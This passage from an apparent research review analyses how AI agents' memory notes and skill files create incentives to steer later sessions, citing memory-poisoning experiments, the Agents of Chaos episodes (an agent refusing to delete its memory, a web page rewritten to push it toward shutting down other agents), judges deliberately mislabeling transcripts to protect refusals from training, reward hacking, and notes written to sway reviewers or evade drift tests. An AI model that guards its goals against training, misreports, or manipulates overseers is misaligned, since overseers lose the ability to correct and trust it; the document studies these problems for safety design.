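The experiment used 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated three blocks of three malicious tasks with three blocks of three related harmless ones, then gave the agent three more harmless tasks in a new session. The agents were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent used five skill-writing methods, and Hermes also used its own, for a total of 21 combinations.

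All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in a new session, and 15 caused harm there, or 14 according to a second AI judge. The step at which a method failed varied between agents. For example, the SkillOpt method wrote unsafe skills on OpenClaw, but no later session retrieved them.

Two comparisons support the claim that the malicious tasks caused the harm. Agents without a skill library caused almost no harm in the new session. When Mao and colleagues kept the library but replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, agents caused harm in an average of 1.5% of tasks, down from 13.1%.

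A few malicious tasks were enough to raise harm in the new session. In a test of two combinations, harm was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% baseline is much higher than the 1.5% in the other comparison, so the size of the first increase is more informative than the levels.

In most combinations, a separate program writes the skills from a log of the agent's work, so the agent does not decide what to store. The party with a clear incentive is the attacker:

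malicious task → skill → later session → harm

Mao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows that the system learns from its tasks but can't see the library or the later requests. The harm appears to be a by-product of the agent keeping a useful procedure. In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, the agent completed more of the new session's tasks with a library than without one.

A test of safeguards on OpenClaw fits this reading. SafeEvolve, the researchers' own filter, deletes unsafe passages from new skills and later retires skills that have led to harm. It reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but also reduced task completion from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version that filtered only for usefulness reduced harm to 8.0% and raised task completion to 72.0%. If the skills had been useful because of their unsafe steps, selecting for usefulness should have kept those steps.

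The percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. All the agents ran on one model, and attackers wrote nearly half the tasks. Mao and colleagues also built the tasks around three patterns that had already produced an unsafe skill or a harmful result in trials.

### Restoring an instruction file

Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's original instruction file fixes problems that began with an edit to that file, using GPT-4.1-mini. The original file told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty, while the edited file told it to be decisive and leave out most caveats. While the edited file was in place, the agent could store memories of a series of user messages. Tallam then restored the original file and kept the memories.

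A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the agent's advice on a scale from 1 to 7. The trait score measures how far the advice showed the decisive style of the edited file:

| Instruction file | Stored memories | Trait score | Awareness of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Edited | Formed under the edited file | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Original, restored | Formed under the edited file | 5.4 | 4.0 |

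The share of the shift that remained after the restoration is

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

By the same calculation, 94% of the loss in awareness of uncertainty remained, so the result depends on which score one uses.

The test used only one model, one judge and five tasks, including deciding whether to release a software fix and how to handle a suspicious payment. Each task received one score, so a one-point change on a single task would move the 68% figure by 4 percentage points. Tallam calls the evidence preliminary.

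The content of the memories is a more serious problem. The user messages asked for speed and few caveats, and one asked the agent to remember that its team valued momentum over completeness. An agent that stored and later followed these requests would score high on the trait even if nobody had edited its file. Tallam did not test the same messages with the original file in place throughout. If that test also produced a score of about 5.4, the edit would have contributed nothing to the shift that remained.

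The result shows that restoring one file may not restore the agent's earlier behaviour if other stored text stays in place. It gives no evidence that the agent stored the memories to protect its new style. The user's request to remember is enough to explain why it stored them.

### Three weeks of self-written files

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, their own virtual machines and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents could edit every file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. Some ran on Kimi K2.5 and others on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

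*How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (Agents of Chaos, 2026) records what three of the agents, Ash, Doug and Mira, wrote over 22 days. They made 707 edits to text files across 335 sessions, about two per session. Only 71 of these edits, one in ten, were to MEMORY.md, the main file for long-term memory. The others were to files such as daily logs, task lists and long essays that, according to the record, no researcher had requested.

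The agents wrote often, but their reasons can't be inferred from the totals. OpenClaw prompts an agent to save important information before it compacts the context, so some of the writing followed an instruction. Shapira and colleagues also report that the agents rarely used the scheduling features that would have let them act on their own, and usually asked people for instructions.

One episode looks like an agent protecting its memory. After Ash named several researchers in a public post, one of them demanded several concessions. Ash removed the names from its files and agreed to leave the server. It first offered to delete MEMORY.md too, but then refused, saying it would then "cease existing as a coherent agent". A realistic agent, in the sense used earlier, would have a reason to refuse, because deleting the file would change what its later sessions do.

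A later episode is evidence against a firm aim of this kind. A researcher took the display name of Ash's owner, opened a new private channel, and told Ash to delete its persistent files, including its memory and the description of its character. Ash complied. The requests in the two cases differed both in who seemed to be asking and in how much pressure came before them, so it's unclear which factor mattered, though deference to an apparent owner would explain both outcomes.

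The attacker also had Ash rewrite MEMORY.md under the name Amber. A later session restored the old name, but the edit record contains no overwrite of MEMORY.md in that session. As in Tallam's test, a visible part of the agent's identity can return before all the stored text has been restored.

An outsider can even change what an agent reads without causing a new write. Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in memory. The text itself was on a web page that the researcher could edit:

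Ash's write → link → page → Ash's later decision

researcher's edit → page

The researcher later added special days on which agents should behave in certain ways, such as trying to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time when told to follow the page, but eventually complied in every case after the researcher reworded the instructions. A log of edits to Ash's files would not show these changes.

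After Doug warned that a researcher's requests for files looked like manipulation, Mira announced a "lesson learned" and said it would stop complying, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of this in its memory files. If Mira's goal was for later sessions to follow the new policy, storing it would have served that goal. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive was present but Mira did not pursue it.

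These are single cases from an exploratory study that was designed to find failures and did not estimate how often they occur. The setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people away from the agent's communication channels.

### Reasoning about future training

Most of the evidence that models consider their effect on later versions of themselves comes from training, where a model's actions can affect later versions by changing the weights. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe reasoning they noticed while reviewing standard tests of GLM-5.3 at Apollo Research. The model sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. The tests did not mention training or future models,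 and nobody had tried to prompt this reasoning.

GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect those goals. Their best guess is that GLM-5.3's habit of protecting its goals developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI reports similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In some examples, the model avoided behaviour that training could reinforce. In others, it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway, so the reasoning does not always determine the action.

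A transcript that mentions future training is weak evidence that an incentive affected the model's behavior, because the model might have acted the same way without that thought. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, addressed this by changing the consequence while keeping the task fixed. They asked models to judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed an instruction, using transcripts in which it had refused on ethical grounds, for example when told to help with mass surveillance. The right answer was always "non-compliant".

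In the standard condition, the prompt said that transcripts with this label would serve as negative examples in training, which would discourage such refusals in future models. In the reversed condition, it said that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be the negative examples. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls in the standard condition and 3.3% in the reversed one. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 85.6% and 16.7% of calls, respectively, and in 27.8% when the prompt stated no consequence.

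The transcripts and the correct label were identical in all conditions, so the stated consequence caused the difference. In a causal influence diagram, these judges acted as though they had an incentive on the later model:

label → training data → later weights → later refusals

Other causes also contributed to the wrong labels. Some judges counted an ethical refusal as compliance with a higher rule. When Lynch and colleagues defined the labels more strictly, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels in the standard condition fell to 6.7%. But it gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to choose. When the original prompt included an option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls.

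Models from other companies gave wrong labels much less often, between 1.1% and 14.4% of the time in the standard condition. The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so these lower rates do not show that the other models would be reliable in cases they treat as more important.

A label and a note have similar positions in the diagram, since each is an output that something stores and that later affects a decision. A note takes a shorter route:

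note → file → later session

An agent needs to know less to plan a note than to plan its effect on training, because its system prompt often says that later sessions will read the file, so it doesn't have to guess how developers will use its output. These findings still apply to notes in one respect, which is that some models can take a later decision into account and, at least when a prompt spells out the consequence, change their output because of it.

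Models may have less reason to plan the effects of a note than those of a change to the weights, even though a note's effects are easier to plan. The wrong labels protected behaviour that Claude models appear to value strongly, whereas most notes concern matters such as which package manager to use. A note also reaches fewer sessions than a change to the weights, and a user can delete it.

### How to tell an incentive from drift

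An experimenter can use the same method on notes by changing what a note will do, telling the writer, and comparing what it writes. The erasure test from the previous section is one version, and there are two others:

| What the experimenter changes | Expected result if the agent writes for the later effect | Expected result if it writes from habit |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold will erase the notes after the session | It keeps only notes that help with the present task | Much the same notes |
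| A different agent, or a person, will read the notes | It adapts them to what that reader can use or will approve | Much the same notes |
| The reader will have a different goal | It withholds or slants facts that the reader would use against the writer's goal | Much the same notes |

Erasing the notes removes the arrow from the stored note M to the later decision R, along with any incentive that works only through R. The task should be short enough that the agent doesn't need the notes before the session ends.

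An agent told "your notes will be erased" may interpret this as an instruction not to write any. One solution is to mention erasure in both conditions and vary only whether the scaffold deletes the notes before the next session or a year later.

Changing who reads an agent's notes helps distinguish an incentive to inform from an incentive to please. Suppose an agent writes "always ask before deleting files" in its notes when a user will read them, but not when only its later sessions will. The agent is then probably writing the line to get the user's approval.

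In the two-module example, changing the reader's goal can help show whether the writer takes the reader into account or reports faults from habit. Suppose session 1's goal is the right repair, but it learns that session 2's goal will be to keep the machine broken. If session 1 names the faulty module and session 2 relies on the note, session 2 will repair the other module. If session 1 leaves the note blank, session 2 will repair module A, which is less likely to be faulty, and this will accidentally be the right repair 40% of the time. A writer that takes the reader into account would stop naming the fault, while one that reports faults from habit would continue. A model strongly committed to reporting what it knows might also continue, so a truthful note here doesn't prove habit.

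To measure drift in the same experiment, the researcher can keep all the notes, including those the writer expected to be erased, and give each set to new sessions. Suppose, with invented figures, that new sessions refuse harmful requests at these rates:

- 99% with no notes
- 80% with notes whose writer expected them to be erased
- 60% with notes whose writer expected them to be kept

The writer of the second set of notes did not expect anyone to read them, so the 19-point fall they cause is drift. The further 20-point fall depends on the writer's expectation that the notes would last. Even this would not prove that the writer wanted fewer refusals, because it may have written longer notes to be helpful, and longer notes may reduce refusals more as a side effect. Comparing sets of equal length would help to rule this out. With one request per session, about 80 sessions per condition would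 be enough to detect a difference between 80% and 60% four times in five, at the usual 5% significance level.

Shao, Mao, Tallam and Shapira and their colleagues compared how agents behaved with different memories, but did not vary what the agents expected to happen to their notes. The environment that Mao and colleagues built would suit an experiment varying those expectations, since it already records every change to the library and isolates each session. The experiment would also need a system in which the agent itself decides what to save.

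The agent also has to believe what the experimenter tells it. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. An agent that doubts its notes will be erased may write the same notes in both conditions, and the experimenter could mistake this for habit. Asking the agent at the end of each session what it expects to happen to the notes would partly check for this.

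## Designs that change the incentive to write

Erasing an agent's notes can help an experimenter find out why it writes them. It can also take away a reason for writing, if a developer does it after every task. Each of the designs below changes the diagram or the agent's utility, and most also lose something useful.

### Erasing memory and locking files

Wiping memory between tasks, as in the erasure test, removes the link from M to R and the incentive that depends on it. In the two-module example, this lowers expected utility from 1 to 0.6.

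On some tasks, removing memory lowers success far more. In *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), agents succeeded at about 53% of tasks with the memory systems Mem0 or LangMem and at 0.8% to 1.5% without memory. The tasks depended heavily on stored information, so these figures show how far success falls where memory matters most. Mem0 kept much less of the source material than LangMem and did about as well, so a developer may be able to restrict writing considerably without lowering success much.

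Erasure also closes only one route. If session 1 gains from session 2's success, it can store its note somewhere the scaffold does not clear:

W → outside file → R

The notes that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki took a route of this kind.

Making an instruction file read-only removes the arrow from the agent's decision to the file but keeps the arrow from the file to later sessions. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores that a developer can attach as read-only, so that the file system rejects any write. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide read-only store alongside writable stores for individual users.

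The drawback is that the agent can't correct an outdated line. It can still ask the user to change the file, so the path W → user → file remains. It can also put an instruction in a writable store. One of Anthropic's sample memories is an instruction: "Always use tabs, not spaces."

### Scoring the agent as if the file had not changed

A developer can instead leave the file writable and change what training rewards. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate state", meaning a part of the world that an agent could easily manipulate to bad effect and for which a reward is hard to specify. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

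Let Z be the delicate variable, a the agent's action, and ā a default action. The agent's score for a is

U(a, Z_ā)

This is the utility if a had all its usual effects except those through Z, with Z instead taking the value it would have had under ā. The agent can still change Z, but doing so does not raise its score. In the diagram of what the agent optimises, no path leads from its decision to Z, so it has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

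In their example, an agent is on its way to an ice cream. The long path is worth 1 because the ice cream melts. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, so it still responds to the delicate variable but doesn't use it as a means.

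The developer has to choose a baseline for Z. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three:

- Simulate what would happen to Z under a trusted policy.
- Apply a rule for how Z usually changes.
- Hold Z at its present value.

The baseline must not depend on the agent's action; otherwise, the incentive to write returns. Over several steps, experiments alone cannot determine the path-specific score, so calculating it requires a simulation or further assumptions.

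An instruction file makes part of this easier. In a training run, the developer can let session 1 edit the file, restore the old text before session 2 starts, and score the result. The developer would still need to simulate a user who reacted to the edit before the old text was restored.

When the objective is applied to the whole note in the two-module example, it removes session 1's incentive to inform session 2 along with its incentive to steer it. Suppose the baseline is a blank note. Session 2 repairs B when the note is blank, so session 1 scores 0.6 whatever it writes, and the 0.4 gain from an honest note no longer counts toward its objective. If writing takes any effort, session 1 does best by writing nothing.

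### Separating facts from instructions

A natural refinement is to split the memory into two files and protect only the instructions. Session 1's score then uses the facts it actually stored and the old instructions:

W → facts → R → U

A truthful entry about the fault still raises the score from 0.6 to 1, but changing the instructions to "always repair module A" gains the agent nothing. The agent also loses its incentive to write good instructions, such as a reminder to run the tests before saving.

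Facts and instructions are hard to separate in ordinary language. Anthropic's line about tabs could be a fact about a user's preferences or an instruction to later sessions, and an agent that reads it may act on it the same way wherever it is stored. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge the more general problem that it's unclear how to divide the world into variables in real settings. In Tallam's test, the memories preserved about two thirds of a change in style after the instruction file was restored.

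Even if instructions are perfectly separated from facts, a writer can still use the facts to steer session 2. If session 2 believes whatever is in the facts file, a writer that wants module A repaired can write there that A is faulty, without giving any instruction. Protecting the instructions may therefore just shift the writer's effort to the facts file.

Facts can also turn into instructions later. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process in which Claude reads a memory store and past transcripts and produces a reorganised store with new insights. If such a process derived instructions from stored facts, the diagram would contain another path:

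W → facts → instructions → R

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt remove the incentive on the delicate variable by cutting the arrows into it from both the agent's action and the rest of the state. A developer would therefore also have to hold the derived instructions at their baseline, which requires knowing which instructions came from session 1's entries.

### Fixed goals and baseline writers

Under another objective, described earlier, the agent plans as if its goal will not change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt classify this as a path-specific objective that holds the goal at its present value. It removes the incentive to influence the goal but does not change the incentive to write notes about the world. Session 1 still gains 0.4 from an honest note, and a writer who wants A repaired still gains from a false one.

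One can also change what the reader sees. Suppose session 2 receives the note that a fixed baseline writer would have stored, not the note that session 1 chose:

F → baseline writer → baseline note → R

No causal path leads from session 1's choice of words to session 2, so session 1 gains nothing by choosing one wording over another. This design is based on the counterfactual reward function of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in which the agent pursues the reward function it would have had if a fixed, safe policy had been acting all along. In the rocks-and-diamonds game, the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the reward function to favour diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

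The table gives the probability of the right repair under each design, assuming that session 2 believes any report of the fault and repairs B if it finds no report, that session 1 writes nothing when it has nothing to gain, and that the baseline writer copies the fault report word for word.

| Design | Session 1 wants the right repair | Session 1 wants module A repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary note | 1 | 0.4 |
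| Memory erased | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Whole note protected | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Only instructions protected | 1 | 0.4 |
| Baseline writer | 1 | 1 |

The baseline writer does well here because the fault report exists before session 1 acts. If session 1 had to find the fault with a test that the baseline policy would not have run, the baseline note would be blank and the probability would drop to 0.6. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues identify the same drawback in their design, where the agent may ignore a real update that would not have happened under the safe policy.

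A developer could try to avoid this drawback by having a fixed program summarise session 1's actual transcript, but session 1 could then gain by producing a transcript that leads to a convenient summary. The more the baseline writer's output depends on session 1's work, the more session 1 can influence that output.

If the reader must estimate the baseline note from the real one, session 1 has an incentive to make the real note a better guide to the baseline note. This assumes that the stored material is private, uninformative about the world and not itself rewarded. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also suggest combining their two approaches, so that the agent plans as if the learning process will not change. Applied to memory, this would let a user replace a bad baseline writer without the agent resisting.

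### A reviewer between writer and reader

Most products that restrict writes rely on a person's approval. In Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review*, a coding agent drafts a memory and the user approves, edits or discards it. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates* describes an agent that pauses before every save. In Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), review is optional when Claude reorganises memory.

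Approval adds a decision, V, which belongs to the reviewer:

W → draft → V → M → R → U

The reviewer can stop a false or harmful note, but every useful note now also depends on V, so the writer has an incentive to influence the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer approves a plain, truthful note 50% of the time, but 90% of the time if it adds "confirmed by tests". Without a note, session 2 repairs B, which gives an expected utility of 0.6. The writer's expected utility is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 with the plain note and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 with the addition. The writer therefore gains 0.16 by adding the phrase, even if nobody ran a test.

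Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, measured how well different rules decide which notes to store. Their own rule, GovMem, checks whether repeated observations are independent, since five agents may repeat one mistaken source. It then stores a candidate, rejects it, or sends it to a person. They compared its choices with human labels on 120 candidate memories from their own project:

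| Rule | Stored memories that people judged unsafe to store | Good memories stored automatically | Candidates sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the source and scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| Ask GPT-5.5 | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
| Send everything that isn't independent to a person | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |

GovMem was barely safer than the simpler rule in the third row, which stored about twice as many of the good memories. On Qi and colleagues' 35 held-out candidates, 11.1% of the memories GovMem stored were unsafe (interval 0 to 37.5%).

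A harder test used 133 candidate notes from public records of coding agents. Human reviewers judged none of them safe to store automatically. Eleven had passed a verification check, often because they contained standard output from testing software that looked like confirmation. Qi and colleagues picked the notes as a stress test, so the result is not an estimate for ordinary notes. The two reviewers chose the same label for only 58.6% of the notes, though most disagreements were about whether to reject a note or examine it further. No agent stood to gain from having these notes approved. An agent that learned which phrases looked like confirmation could get more notes approved.

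### Training on approval

Approval can also serve as the training reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful its action will be, with no credit for rewards from later steps. They prove from the diagram that such an agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards, though it still has one on the approval itself.

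In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests resemble a note, because the model's later work depended on them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

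In the repair-note example, an overseer who saw the fault report could approve truthful notes because they are likely to help. The agent in session 1 would then learn to write them without receiving credit for session 2's success. However, training would not encourage notes whose usefulness the overseer failed to foresee. The overseer must also predict a note's usefulness without using the actual outcome, since using it would restore the path through session 2.

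*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses part of the incentive to influence the overseer. Its algorithm draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, and the overseer rates the other.

Suppose an honest note deserves a rating of 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, but storing the flattering note puts the overseer in a good mood, which adds 1 to the rating they give next. If the overseer rates the stored note, a flattering note gets 1.5 and an honest one 0.8, so training favours flattery. If the overseer instead rates a draft sampled independently of the stored note, and the agent stores a flattering note with probability q, an honest draft averages 0.8 + q and a flattering one 0.5 + q, so training favours honesty.

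The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. A draft that persuades the overseer through its own wording breaks this assumption, because the effect is specific to that draft. Approval before storage has the same strength and weakness, because the stored note cannot affect its own approval but the draft can.

### Records of who wrote what

An authorship record adds a node to the diagram, with information links to the reader and to anyone who audits the memory, and leaves the existing arrows in place. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a version in which each entry names its writer (the user, an agent, a tool or an outside source) and includes a trust level, a list of the entries it came from, and a digital signature that covers the whole record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the supporting evidence too, and distinguishing raw observations from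 facts that an agent extracted or inferred.

With reliable signatures, session 2 can check who wrote an entry instead of judging whether it would have written the entry itself. The list of parent entries also helps when an agent copies an outsider's claim into its own note, because the agent's name alone would make the claim look trustworthy. However, an agent can still sign a test log it invented.

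Records can deter false entries if someone acts on the records. In the earlier progress log example, session 1 gained 0.3 by marking unfinished features as done. If an audit catches half of such entries, a penalty above 0.6 makes a truthful log better for session 1. The penalty has to reach the session that wrote the log, and in training, whether it does depends on the credit span. Records may also create a new incentive. If readers give more weight to entries written by the user, session 1 can gain by persuading the user to write the entry.

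### Version histories

A version history lets a person undo a write after seeing its effects. In the diagram, a later decision by the user has an arrow into the next version of the memory:

M1 → user's decision → M2

Both Anthropic and Google save an unchangeable version each time a memory changes. Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, though it always keeps the recent versions of a live memory. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, Google keeps versions for 365 days by default, and developers can turn the history off. After someone deletes a memory, Google keeps its history available for up to 48 hours.

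Rollback shortens the time over which a write can benefit its writer. A false entry that gains its writer 0.1 in each of ten later sessions gains 1 in total, but only 0.2 if the user restores the old text after two sessions. The writer then has an incentive to keep the user from noticing. Tallam's result suggests that restoring a single entry may also leave the false text's effects in other entries.

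Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, save the whole memory at every write and restore it as a unit. They let an agent see a full series of conversations, asked it to return to an earlier point, and questioned it about what it should have known then. Telling the model to forget was much less effective than changing what it could read. With Llama-3.1-8B, the answers' overlap with the correct answer was 2.3% when they only told the model to ignore later information, 28.9% when it searched the memory for relevant entries, and 36.1% with ChronoMem.

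Users can request a rollback in ordinary language, but on the same conversations, the system's first choice was the right version only 20.5% of the time. A full rollback also discards every useful note written since the restored version, and it can't undo effects outside the memory, such as an email the agent has sent.

### Drift without an incentive

Removing an incentive does not prevent the protected variable from changing. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's method, path-specific scoring, is safe only for variables they call stable, meaning that side effects on them are unlikely to be harmful. They tested it on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without making the recommendations less accurate, but it did not stop the drift. Even random recommendations caused some.

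The weakening of SE-Agent's refusals was a similar side effect. Refusals did not affect its score, so a path-specific objective that held them at a baseline would not change what the agent learned.

Reducing drift therefore requires limiting what reaches the reader, regardless of why it was written. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* offers some evidence from attacks on memory. Turning on LangMem's memory management cut the attack success rate from 47.3% to 22.5%, while the success rate on ordinary tasks fell by only half a percentage point. Retrieving more entries raised both rates in all four systems tested. These were planted attacks, so the figures may not apply to gradual drift.

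A developer can also test for drift directly by giving a fixed set of requests to new sessions, some with the accumulated memory and some without, and restoring an earlier version if the answers differ too much. This test adds a path of its own:

notes → answers on the test → rollback → later sessions

An agent that gains from keeping its notes can now gain by writing notes that leave the test answers unchanged. Keeping the test requests out of the agent's transcripts and memory makes this harder, but the causal path remains as long as the test result determines which notes are kept.
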